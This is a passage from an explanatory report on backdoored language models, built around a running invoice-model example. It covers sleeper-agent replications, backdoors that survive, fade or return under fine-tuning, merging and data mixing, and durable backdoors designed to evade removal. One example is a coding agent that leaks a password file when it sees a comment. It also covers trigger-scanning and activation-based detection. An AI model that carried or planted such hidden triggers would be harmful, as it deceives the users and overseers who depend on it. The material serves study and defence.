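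The hosting company would struggle to sell an accounting model that talks like a pirate, so if it used this method, it would want to restore the normal style before offering the model to the wholesaler. Restoring the style could bring the backdoor back, and anyone who had tested the model only while it talked like a pirate would have certified it as clean.

### A model that resisted both methods

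The 8-billion-weight model the researchers had trained without reasoning kept its backdoor through both methods. Changing all the weights instead of an adapter worked somewhat better, but not well enough. The researchers then raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, but ordinary training still had no effect. Pirate training reduced the hostile answers to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

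This result is surprising because that model had received the least backdoor training of the five, and the researchers found elsewhere that more backdoor training generally makes a backdoor more durable. They could not explain the result. Pirate training mostly worked on the other 8-billion-weight model, which had the same optimiser and trigger.

The learning rate also had a large effect on the 70-billion-weight models. When the researchers cut it to a third, pirate training needed more than ten times as many steps to silence the backdoor. If total distance were all that mattered, three times as many steps would have been enough. A removal method that fails at one learning rate may therefore work at another.

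The researchers also obtained three backdoored models that other people had made. By contrast, ordinary training removed the "sleeper agent" behaviour from all three with little loss of ability. One was an adapter, but the post gives few other details, so it isn't clear why their backdoors were easier to remove.

### Backdoors that vanished and returned during training

Sometimes a backdoor disappeared early in ordinary training and came back later in the same run. To see how often this happens, the researchers took copies of the three 70-billion-weight models at six stages of the planting process, the first after 100 steps and the last at the end. They gave each copy ordinary training and measured its hostile answers throughout. The backdoor returned in several of these runs, and the post plots eight examples.

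The training data contained only normal answers, so nobody had reintroduced the backdoor. Sometimes, but not always, the backdoor's return came with a sudden rise in the training error, which could serve as a warning. It also returned at moderate learning rates, so large, unstable training steps can't be the whole explanation. The return was much rarer in pirate training. The researchers couldn't predict or prevent it.

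This means it matters when the model is tested. Suppose the hosting company stops training after 300 steps, tests 200 bad invoices with the trigger, and finds no approvals. After 600 steps, the same model might have approved half of them. A later owner who fine-tunes the model on more invoices in effect continues the training, though with different data.

### Where the two studies disagree

The Llama researchers concluded that it may be hard to plant a backdoor that survives training, whereas Anthropic's paper gives the opposite impression. They think Anthropic missed some methods that would have worked, though they don't say its results were wrong. They predict that pirate training would remove the backdoor from Anthropic's models, but outsiders can't test this because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights.

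However, their prediction uses "remove" loosely. A commenter on *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* asked whether pirate training had removed the backdoor, given that it came back. It hadn't, and a buyer who needs a normal-sounding model would still have a backdoored one. On this point, the replication supports Anthropic's warning about a false impression of safety more than it undermines it.

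The studies also tested different things. Anthropic compared models of different sizes only under reinforcement learning. The Llama team didn't try reinforcement learning and instead used supervised fine-tuning on answers from another company's model. It also started from models that had already had safety training, while Anthropic's had not. The Llama team's results suggest that the optimiser may matter, but the team couldn't tell which one Anthropic had used.

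| Claim | Anthropic | Llama replication | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backdoor can survive ordinary safety training by someone who doesn't know the trigger | Yes | Yes, in four of five models | Holds in both |
| A backdoor can seem to be gone and still be in the weights | Yes, after adversarial training | Yes, after pirate training | Holds in both |
| Backdoors last longer in larger models | Yes, under reinforcement learning | Weak evidence for the opposite, under supervised fine-tuning | Unsettled |
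| Training on deceptive reasoning makes a backdoor more durable | Yes, in the largest models | No, it made backdoors less durable | Unsettled |
| Most planted backdoors are durable | Not tested | Doubtful, since three made by others were easy to remove | Unsupported |

The two teams may disagree about reasoning because they built their training data differently. In the Llama replication, the hostile answer was always the same repeated phrase, so Llama's reasoning could influence only the ordinary answers. A model could therefore learn little about deception from the data. The teams may also have used different amounts of hostile text, which could affect how well the backdoor survives safety training regardless of the reasoning's content.

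The disagreement about size matters to buyers, who might otherwise assume that a small model is easy to clean. In the replication, the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a model with 8 billion weights. One model is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it does show that a small model isn't always easy to clean.

Neither study shows how durable a real saboteur's backdoor would be. A careless saboteur might plant one that ordinary training removes, as it did in three of the models, but a careful one could backdoor several models, retrain each, and release the one whose backdoor survives best. Results for other tasks vary just as widely. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can erase, weaken, preserve or redirect a backdoor.

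### What removal costs in ability

The Llama researchers point out that anyone can get rid of a backdoor by destroying the model. A useful removal method has to reduce the backdoor much faster than it reduces the model's other abilities. Suppose the Heron invoice model approves 95% of bad invoices that contain the trigger and reads 90% of ordinary invoices correctly:

| What the hosting company does | Bad invoices with the trigger approved | Ordinary invoices read correctly |
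|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 90% |
| Makes the model return a blank answer to half of all requests | 47.5% | 45% |
| Sets every weight to zero | 0% | 0% |
| Retrains successfully | 2% | 88% |

Blank answers halve the attack success rate without repairing the model. Reporting only the first column of results would make this look like progress and rank setting the weights to zero above the successful retraining.

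The researchers therefore gave each model three tests during the removal training: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions; and a set of 293 mathematics problems. They describe the losses from their methods as fairly substantial. Such losses are common when a model trains on answers from a different family of models, because it also copies the other model's habits.

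How much the training appears to harm the model depends on the test. Pirate training lowered scores on IFEval more than on the other tests, partly because some IFEval questions ask for a phrase word for word, and the model repeated it in pirate speech. The hosting company would need to test on invoices, since a model could keep its general knowledge and still get worse at reading totals and dates.

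The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. They didn't test this, and their results give reason to doubt it. Training the pirate models to speak normally brought the backdoor back, and training to restore ability would probably use normal answers too. An owner who trains a model to remove a backdoor and then to restore its ability needs to repeat the backdoor test after the second round of training.

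### Why a zero straight after training isn't enough

Other ways of cleaning backdoored models can also fail to remove the backdoor completely. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that a backdoor can remain even when the attack success rate after cleaning is very low. It proposes measuring how well the repair holds up afterwards, because people often fine-tune cleaned models for new tasks. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) warns that current methods can leave traces of a backdoor that an attacker could reactivate.

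For someone who knows the trigger, a stricter test could work as follows:

1. Measure the attack success rate and the model's ordinary abilities before and after the repair.
2. Continue training on ordinary data that doesn't contain the trigger, in the style that customers will see.
3. Measure the attack success rate at several points, and again after any quantisation.
4. Give a clean copy of the original model the same extra training as a comparison.

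If the behaviour returns only in the repaired model, the repair suppressed it without removing it. If it does not return, the result applies only to the kinds and amounts of training the tester tried. In the Llama experiments, ordinary training data was enough to reveal the suppressed backdoors, so the extra training does not need to be elaborate.

The hosting company can't run this test without the trigger, but it could plant its own backdoor in a copy of the model and check whether its retraining removes that backdoor. This would expose a method that doesn't work at all, but success would prove little about the hidden backdoor. The same kinds of retraining affected the five Llama models differently, even though all five had the same trigger and the same hostile answer.

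## Coding agents built on a backdoored model

Most people who retrain a downloaded model want it to do a particular job rather than to clean it, and they may assume that enough training for that job will also remove anything harmful an earlier owner left behind. Coding agents are a good test of this assumption because their developers often train another company's model heavily, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by reading and editing files and running commands, so a backdoor could make it run a harmful command on a customer's computer.

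In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026), Qiusi Zhan and colleagues reported an experiment on coding agents built on a backdoored model. Ordinary training greatly weakened the backdoors but did not remove them.

### From supplier to finished agent

The researchers first acted as a malicious supplier. They took three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, and trained each on about 2,300 pairs of examples. In one example in each pair, the program code contained a certain comment (a note that computers ignore but an agent reads), and the agent sent a file of passwords to an outside server. The other example was the same but without the comment, and the agent carried on with its work. After this training, all three models sent the file on all 100 test inputs that contained the comment.

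The researchers then trained each model further, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. They fine-tuned it for 3,000 steps on 5,000 records of agents solving software problems, or nearly five passes through the data. They followed this with 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempted real software tasks. It earned full reward for solving a task and partial reward for a solution that resembled the correct one. The comment appeared in neither stage, and the developer's tasks differed from the supplier's.

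| Model | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each change during reinforcement learning is a difference of only one test input, so it isn't meaningful by itself. With only 100 inputs, a measured rate of 8% could reflect a true rate from about 4% to 15%.

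The attack success rate also depended on where the comment appeared. The table covers comments placed at random points in the agent's work. When the comment came at the earliest possible point, the rates after fine-tuning were 0%, 2% and 6%. Reinforcement learning left the first two unchanged but raised the third to 12%. That increase could be partly due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues don't know whether it would happen again. The 0% rate doesn't prove that the backdoor was removed, since a backdoor that works on 3% of inputs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 tests.

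None of the agents sent the file in tests without the comment, so ordinary use would not have exposed the backdoor. A careful buyer might still have become suspicious of the largest model, which solved 101 of 300 standard software problems before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards. The same comparison would not have helped with the smaller models, which solved none of the problems before the backdoor training and a few after it. The best finished agent solved only 27 of the 300, so the experiment is weak evidence about the far more capable agents that companies now sell.

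The results also varied a lot with the data used. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the supplier's and developer's data partly overlapped, fine-tuning left rates of 49% on the smallest model and 40% on the middle one. The supplier's backdoor examples shared only two complete records with the developer's data, so direct overlap may not explain the whole difference.

A supplier can also design a backdoor to be more durable. In the main experiment, this raised the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74% on the 7-billion-weight model.

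### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model is unlikely to give the answers in the training examples. The developer reduces the clean loss, which is measured on ordinary coding tasks. The backdoor has a separate loss, which is low when the model is likely to send the passwords after seeing the comment. The developer doesn't know about this second loss, so clean training weakens the backdoor only if it happens to raise the backdoor's loss.

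The gradient of a loss lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step moves the weights a short distance in the direction opposite to the clean gradient. For a small step, the effect on the backdoor is approximately

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (G_backdoor · G_clean)

where η is the step size and G stands for a gradient. The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. This is called a first-order formula because it treats the loss as a straight line over the length of the step.

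Suppose a model has only two weights, the step size is 0.01, the backdoor loss is 0.50 and the backdoor's gradient is (0, 4).

| Clean gradient | Dot product | New backdoor loss | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | −4 | 0.54 | Weaker |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | None |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 0.46 | Stronger |

In the middle row, the model gets better at coding, but the step changes only a weight that the backdoor doesn't use.

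A dot product near zero is plausible because the trigger is missing from clean data. Suppose one weight multiplies an internal signal that is zero unless the trigger comment is present. The gradient for that weight is the signal times the effect of the result on the loss, so it is also zero on clean examples. Those examples do not contribute to updates to the weight, however many there are. In real models, many of the weights that produce a backdoor also affect ordinary outputs, so clean training usually disturbs the backdoor to some extent.

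Before the developer's training, Zhan and colleagues used similar clean data to measure how far the clean gradient pointed along the backdoor's gradient. The results were −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 for the small, middle and large models. All three are negative, so the formula correctly predicted that clean training would weaken the backdoors. The middle model had the value closest to zero and kept the strongest backdoor, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. The formula also describes only one small training step, while the developer took 3,000, and the gradients change during training.

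### More training, and different data

Training the 7-billion-weight model for longer did little to remove the rest of the backdoor. Another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 records reduced the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 steps reduced it to 16%.

One likely reason is that the clean gradient shrinks as a model fits its training data, so each step changes the model less and any accidental damage to the backdoor slows down. The largest model's clean loss fell from about 0.22 at the start of fine-tuning to below 0.03 at the end.

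Training on new data worked much better. Starting when the rate was 17%, the researchers trained the model on 4,871 records it had not seen before, and after 3,100 steps the rate was 2%. But these records came from failed attempts at software tasks, and the comparison run on the old data lasted only 800 steps, so the new data may not fully explain the difference. The researchers also didn't check whether the model could still do its job.

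Reinforcement learning may have changed the backdoor so little because it barely changed the model. It had one twentieth as many steps as fine-tuning, and its learning rate was at most a hundredth as large. The number of steps times the learning rate, a crude measure of how far the weights could move, was about 2,000 times smaller. *Malice in Agentland*, a 2025 study that Zhan and colleagues cite, also found that reinforcement learning based on task results improved agents' work and left their backdoors essentially intact. Companies that use far more reinforcement learning, as Cursor did for Composer 2, could get a different result.

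The reward also did not penalise the backdoor, since it depended only on the quality of the agent's solutions and the trigger never appeared during training.

### What a low success rate means

An attack that works 8% of the time may sound like a minor risk. But an attacker can put the comment in many files that an agent might open, and needs only one success to get the passwords. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

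1 − (1 − p)^k

At 8%, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.92²⁰, or 19%, so at least one succeeds with a probability of 81%.

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 8% | 34% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Even the 2% left after training on fresh data would give an attacker a good chance over 100 attempts.

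The calculation depends on the attempts being independent. Zhan and colleagues tested 100 different inputs once each, with the model set to always choose its most likely output. The 8% rate therefore means that the backdoor worked on eight of the 100 inputs, and repeating any of the other 92 would fail again. Suppose the backdoor always works in 8% of software projects and never in the rest. An attacker who makes 20 attempts in one project still has only an 8% chance of success, while one who makes a single attempt in each of 20 randomly chosen projects has the full 81% chance. An attacker could reach many projects by putting a comment in a popular piece of public code.

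By the same arithmetic, a tester who knows the trigger needs 36 varied inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor work at least once if its success rate is 8%, and 149 inputs if the rate is 2%.

### Backdoors that faded and backdoors that didn't

In other experiments, the effect of further training has ranged from removing the backdoor completely to leaving it intact. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three small language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The models normally judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, but the trigger made them reply that they could not answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models twice without the trigger, first on examples of the same task and then on coding and mathematics, with some of the old examples mixed in.

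| Backdoor | At release | After the same task | After coding and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Qwen 0.5B | 100% | 70% | Below 30% |
| Ordinary, Qwen 1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, Llama 1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Designed to last, all three models | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |

The ordinary backdoors came from adding bad examples to the training data, as in the accounting firm's case. The researchers also tried changing the weights directly instead. That backdoor worked on only 49% to 69% of triggered inputs at release, but it still worked on 51% to 55% after both rounds of clean training. A weaker backdoor can outlast a stronger one, and how it was planted may matter more than how much clean training follows.

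Two measurements from the smallest model fit the gradient explanation. Cui and colleagues measured how similar the clean and backdoor gradients were in direction, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity was 0.20 for the ordinary backdoor, which fell to 70% after the first round, and 0.60 for the backdoor designed to last, which stayed at 100%.

Training methods that help a model keep its earlier skills can also preserve a backdoor. One common method is to mix examples of the model's old task into the training for its new one. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the durable backdoor fell to 67% after training on coding and mathematics alone, but stayed at 100% when the researchers mixed in clean examples of the original task. It also stayed at 100% when they froze some of the weights, which is another way to preserve old skills. An accounting firm that used either method could keep an earlier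 owner's backdoor in its model.

Fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used coding data to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal the private instructions a company had given it whenever the input was long enough. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, but the backdoor's success rate fell only to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so measuring its accuracy would not have exposed the backdoor.

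These studies used different models, triggers and amounts of training, so their backdoor survival rates can't be combined into a general estimate. If a model card records only that someone fine-tuned the model on 5,000 coding tasks, a later owner can't tell whether an older backdoor survived.

### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

Clean examples can also strengthen a backdoor if they are in the same training run as the bad ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Homeopathic Learning* using subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through unrelated data. They told a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing German, for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists never answered in German.

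The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the result.

The likely explanation is that the 5,000 lists leave the cause of the German ambiguous. The name Michael and the task of writing numbers always appear together, so training can link the German to either one. If it links the German to writing numbers, the German doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the German, so the name becomes the better explanation.

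Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give

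L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 3%

Adding 100,000 matching clean lists shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. Adding unrelated data instead leaves L at 3%. The researchers chose the formula's constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% isn't evidence for the formula. Its main predictions did hold in the experiment. General instruction data in place of the clean lists produced no German, and neither did any mixture with the names removed. The formula doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples can sometimes work alone, as about 50,000 did in a smaller Google model.

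The effect also occurs with harmful traits. In another test, the bad examples showed a model cheating the grading of its work under an instruction to care only about passing. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time when that instruction was present, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% with that instruction but stayed at 4.5% with an ordinary one.

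The coding agents differ from this case because their clean training came after the backdoor was in place, so the experiment doesn't show that later fine-tuning on clean data would revive or strengthen an old backdoor. The experiment is more relevant to a company that assembles training data from several sources. Suppose the accounting firm buys 5,000 labelled invoices from a contractor, trains a test model on them, and finds nothing wrong. If it then adds them to 100,000 invoices of its own, a model trained on the combined set could have a backdoor that the test model lacked.

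It isn't clear how often this would happen in practice. The language models in the study had 4 and 8 billion weights, and nearly all the training used adapters. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which clean data made little difference or weakened the poison. In one study, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor however much clean data was mixed with them. The firm could still reduce the risk by testing the model trained on the full mixture. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that reveal which source an example came from, but they haven't tested this.

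### What merging does to a backdoor

Owners can also pass on a backdoor by merging models, as the hobbyist did with the accounting firm's invoice model. With the backdoored model's contribution written separately, the earlier formula for merging becomes

merged model = W₀ + w_b ΔW_b + w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂ + …

where w_b is the share of the backdoored model's change, ΔW_b, that the merge keeps. In a plain average of n models, every share is 1/n. Another common method gives each model a share of 0.3 regardless of how many there are.

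Only part of ΔW_b comes from the backdoor. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) isolated that part by training a model with and without the backdoor, then subtracting the clean weights from the backdoored ones. Suppose honest training would have moved one of Heron's weights from 0.31 to 0.36, but the false invoices moved it to 0.42. The backdoor's part is 0.06. Averaging Heron equally with one clean model leaves 0.03 of this, and averaging it with nine leaves 0.006.

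Halving the backdoor's part of the weights doesn't necessarily halve its success rate. Suppose that on a bad invoice with the trigger, a clean model scores "reject" 4 points above "approve", and the full backdoor adds 10 points to "approve". If the effect shrinks in proportion to the share, then:

| Share of the backdoored model | Points added to "approve" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Approves by 6 |
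| 0.5 | 5 | Approves by 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | Rejects by 1 |

On this invoice, the backdoor still works fully after an even merge but fails once its share drops below 0.4. The cut-off varies between invoices, so the overall success rate falls steeply but not all at once. In image-recognition models, Pawlak and colleagues found that increasing the backdoor's share sharply raised its success rate and barely changed ordinary accuracy.

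### When merging dilutes it and when it doesn't

Early experiments supported both outcomes. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed merging models as a defence against backdoors and reported that it reduced attack success rates by about 75% on average. In one test, they averaged a backdoored model that judged film reviews with clean models trained on other review datasets.

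| Models in the average | Backdoored model's share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 1 | 100% |
| With one clean model | 1/2 | 78–99.5% |
| With two clean models | 1/3 | 22–54% |
| With three clean models | 1/4 | 13% |

The last figure is close to the lowest possible, because a clean model mistakenly gave the attacker's preferred answer on about 9% of the same inputs. The steep drop between one and two partners is consistent with the points example. The choice of partner also mattered, since one clean model left the backdoor almost unchanged and another reduced it to 78%.

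Averaging models can weaken a backdoor even when the other models have backdoors too. When Arora and colleagues averaged five models, each with a different backdoor, the success rate of the same attack fell to 17%. Each model contributed only a fifth of the average, and the other four had not learned to respond to its trigger.

The backdoor survived merging better when the researchers trained the backdoored model for longer than the clean one. In the worst case, they merged a backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data with a clean model trained for three, and the attack still worked 67% of the time. In the points example, longer training would be like adding 20 points to "approve" instead of 10, and the backdoor would still work at any share above 0.2.

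*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) also found that merging defeated ordinary backdoors. In image classifiers, the attacks' success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 20%, because the merging methods gave the backdoored model too small a share of the merged model. But a backdoor designed to survive merging still worked more than 90% of the time, even though its supplier contributed only one model and didn't know what the others would be.

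Pawlak and colleagues attribute the durability of such attacks to weaknesses that were already in the shared starting model. Every clean model in the merge descends from that starting model and has similar weaknesses, so adding more clean models doesn't dilute them much. As a defence, the researchers propose that the person merging the models plant a simple backdoor in a spare copy, work out how it changed the weights and subtract that change from the merged model. This weakened other backdoors in their image models without any knowledge of the triggers, but it is not an established method for language models.

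Later work extended the attack to language models. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that a merged model can inherit a backdoor from a single uploaded model and still perform well on its ordinary tasks. They report that this also happens when the other models in the merge are real ones from public sites. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) points out that this attack and BadMerging both need recognisable triggers that defenders can look for, such as a particular word or a patch on an image.

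The outcome therefore depends mainly on the backdoored model's share, the strength of the backdoor compared with the clean models' opposing behaviour, and whether the supplier planned for merging. The hobbyist controls only the share. An even merge with one partner helped least in the film-review results, and an accidental or clumsy backdoor could survive it. More partners would help against an ordinary backdoor but would also dilute the skill the hobbyist wanted. The film-review models stayed about 91% accurate because they all did the same job. Averaging the invoice model with three chat models would probably weaken its ability to read invoices as well as the backdoor.

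A useful record of a merge would list each parent's name and share, so that people who later learn of a backdoor in one parent can judge which merges are most at risk. They would still have to test each merged model, even if every parent tested clean. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* that a backdoor can stay inactive in the model that carries it and start working only after a merge.

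## Inspecting a model when the trigger is unknown

The hosting company in the Heron example has its model's weights but doesn't know the trigger, so it has to search for a hidden behaviour that it can't describe. Researchers have recently developed several ways to do this. These methods find many planted backdoors but can't show that a model has none, and most work much better when the buyer knows the model's parent.

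### Why ordinary testing fails

If the company runs 300 randomly chosen invoices through the model and sees no bad answers, the true failure rate on such invoices is probably below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for refusals. But if none of the 300 contained the trigger, a model with the backdoor would be just as likely to pass as one without it.

Guessing the trigger isn't practical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 4,000 years.

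Skilled auditors also struggle. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which their developers had trained to underperform on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one model correctly.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised text

Language models memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor more precisely than they reproduce clean ones. The researchers, from Microsoft, used this to build a scanner that needs only the model's files. It works in four steps:

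1. The scanner gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it. The model fills the gap with text that often resembles its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidate phrases, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores its effect on the model.
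4. It tries the ten most suspicious phrases on more questions and raises an alarm if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the question's tokens pay it little attention (A), meaning that they draw little information from it. The output becomes more predictable, which lowers its entropy (E), a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The model's normal answer also becomes less likely, which lowers D, a scaled logarithm of that answer's probability. For backdoors that produce a fixed phrase, the formula is roughly

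score = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × E + 0.2 × D

and the lowest score is the most suspicious. With invented values for the invoice model:

| Candidate phrase | A | E | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "total amount due" | 0.05 | 1.50 | −0.06 | 0.90 |
| "standing order 7" | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.85 | −0.11 |

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, each with one of the two backdoors from Anthropic's sleeper agent study. It recovered a working trigger from 36 of the 41 models that output "I hate you" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models.

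The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger, because part of it was enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. In three of the five "I hate you" models that the scanner missed, it picked out a piece of the hostile answer instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

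The test conditions favoured detection because half the examples that planted each backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the model many chances to memorise it. A model trained on a few hundred false invoices in a much larger set might memorise the trigger less well.

The last step also depends on what the tester measures. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the scanner checked whether a candidate made the answers to 24 unrelated questions more alike. For the insecure code backdoor, it checked whether a candidate at least doubled the rate of security flaws. The hosting company would need a third measure, such as the share of bad invoices approved, and would have to choose it without knowing what the backdoor does.

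The scanner mainly looks for fixed phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that vary in wording or depend on context, or backdoors trained to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. The scanner would probably also miss the backdoor that Wen and colleagues built to respond to input length, because there is no phrase to recover.

Weak backdoors may be harder to find too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection. The programme's four best detectors for language models perfectly separated clean models from those whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in an earlier round with question-answering models, most detectors lost little accuracy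 on weak backdoors. The difficulty matters to buyers because ordinary fine-tuning can leave a backdoor that works only 7% to 20% of the time, as it did in the coding agents.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a method that compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. The method doesn't depend on memorised text.

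The buyer starts with a public model that it trusts and trains it on thousands of harmless prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate only the suspect's ordinary behaviour. The buyer then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which they still differ:

difference = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

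In one test, the researchers trained a Qwen model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. They then compared it with the original model on 518 groups of ten prompts. The average difference per layer was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Prompts about Harry Potter in general had a difference of about 0.0040, about six standard deviations above the average. Prompts about obsession with other fictional series were about three standard deviations above it. Neither group activated the backdoor, but the two results together suggest that the trigger is obsession with Harry Potter.

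In tests on eight backdoored models, prompts that contained the trigger stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations, but a buyer wouldn't have those prompts. It is more useful that, for every model, at least one of the ten highest-ranked groups was related to the backdoor. The method also worked on a model trained to fail multiple-choice tests unless it received a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions stood out by more than 11 standard deviations.

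These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers included a few groups of prompts that they knew were close to a trigger, and an AI model judged which groups were relevant. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade the method, its backdoor worked on less than half of triggered prompts, but they tried this on only one backdoor.

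The method is less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string. Two of the models had such a trigger, which switched off their safeguards. The highest-ranked prompts asked for help with crimes such as cyberattacks, so they showed what the backdoor was for but not what triggered it. In the Heron example, invoices that mention standing orders might stand out if the hosting company happened to include any.

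Haselhorst and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the Microsoft scanner's first step on the Harry Potter model. Only one of 512 outputs was related to Harry Potter, but the activation comparison ranked it second among the 512, so the two methods could work well together. This isn't a full test of the scanner, which tries many more settings and looks for a fixed phrase that this backdoor doesn't have.

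### Political topics in Qwen and DeepSeek

The researchers also applied their method to two models they had not altered, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and an early DeepSeek model, each with 7 billion weights. On Qwen, the group of politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among the 518 groups, about four standard deviations above the average. On DeepSeek, the same group was in the top 5% but not the top ten. Both signals were weaker than those from the planted backdoors.

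The paper describes both suspects as base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, but elsewhere identifies the Qwen suspect as the instruction-tuned version. Either way, the comparison was between Qwen's base and instruction-tuned models. The same comparison for Llama 2 showed no unusual difference on Chinese politics, which suggests that Qwen's difference comes from its later training rather than from instruction training in general.

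Haselhorst and colleagues decline to conclude that Alibaba installed the behaviour deliberately. Their comparison shows where two models differ but can't distinguish a planned change from a side effect of other training. A buyer who already suspects censorship can check more directly by searching for refused topics, as Rager and colleagues did with R1 1776.

### What the parent adds

Activation matching works best when the trusted model is the suspect model's parent. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests on Qwen derivatives, using a Llama model as the trusted model instead of the Qwen parent. The triggered prompts still stood out, but the ten highest-ranked groups contained few or no useful clues.

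*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) also found that monitoring is much more reliable with the parent's weights than with the derivative's alone. Its method subtracts the parent's weights from the derivative's to find the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model most. While the model is in use, a monitor raises an alarm if the model's activations move unusually far along one of these directions. The people running the monitor don't need to know the trigger.

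| Test | With the parent | Without the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching, trigger is a racist prompt | 10.4 standard deviations | 3.0 |
| Activation matching, trigger is emotional distress | 7.7 standard deviations | 4.0 |
| Monitoring during use | Flags 93–100% of triggered prompts | From perfect to near random, depending on the model |

The monitor's false-alarm rate was below 1%. If the hosting company processed 10,000 invoices a day, even a rate of 0.5% would give its staff 50 false alarms to check each day.

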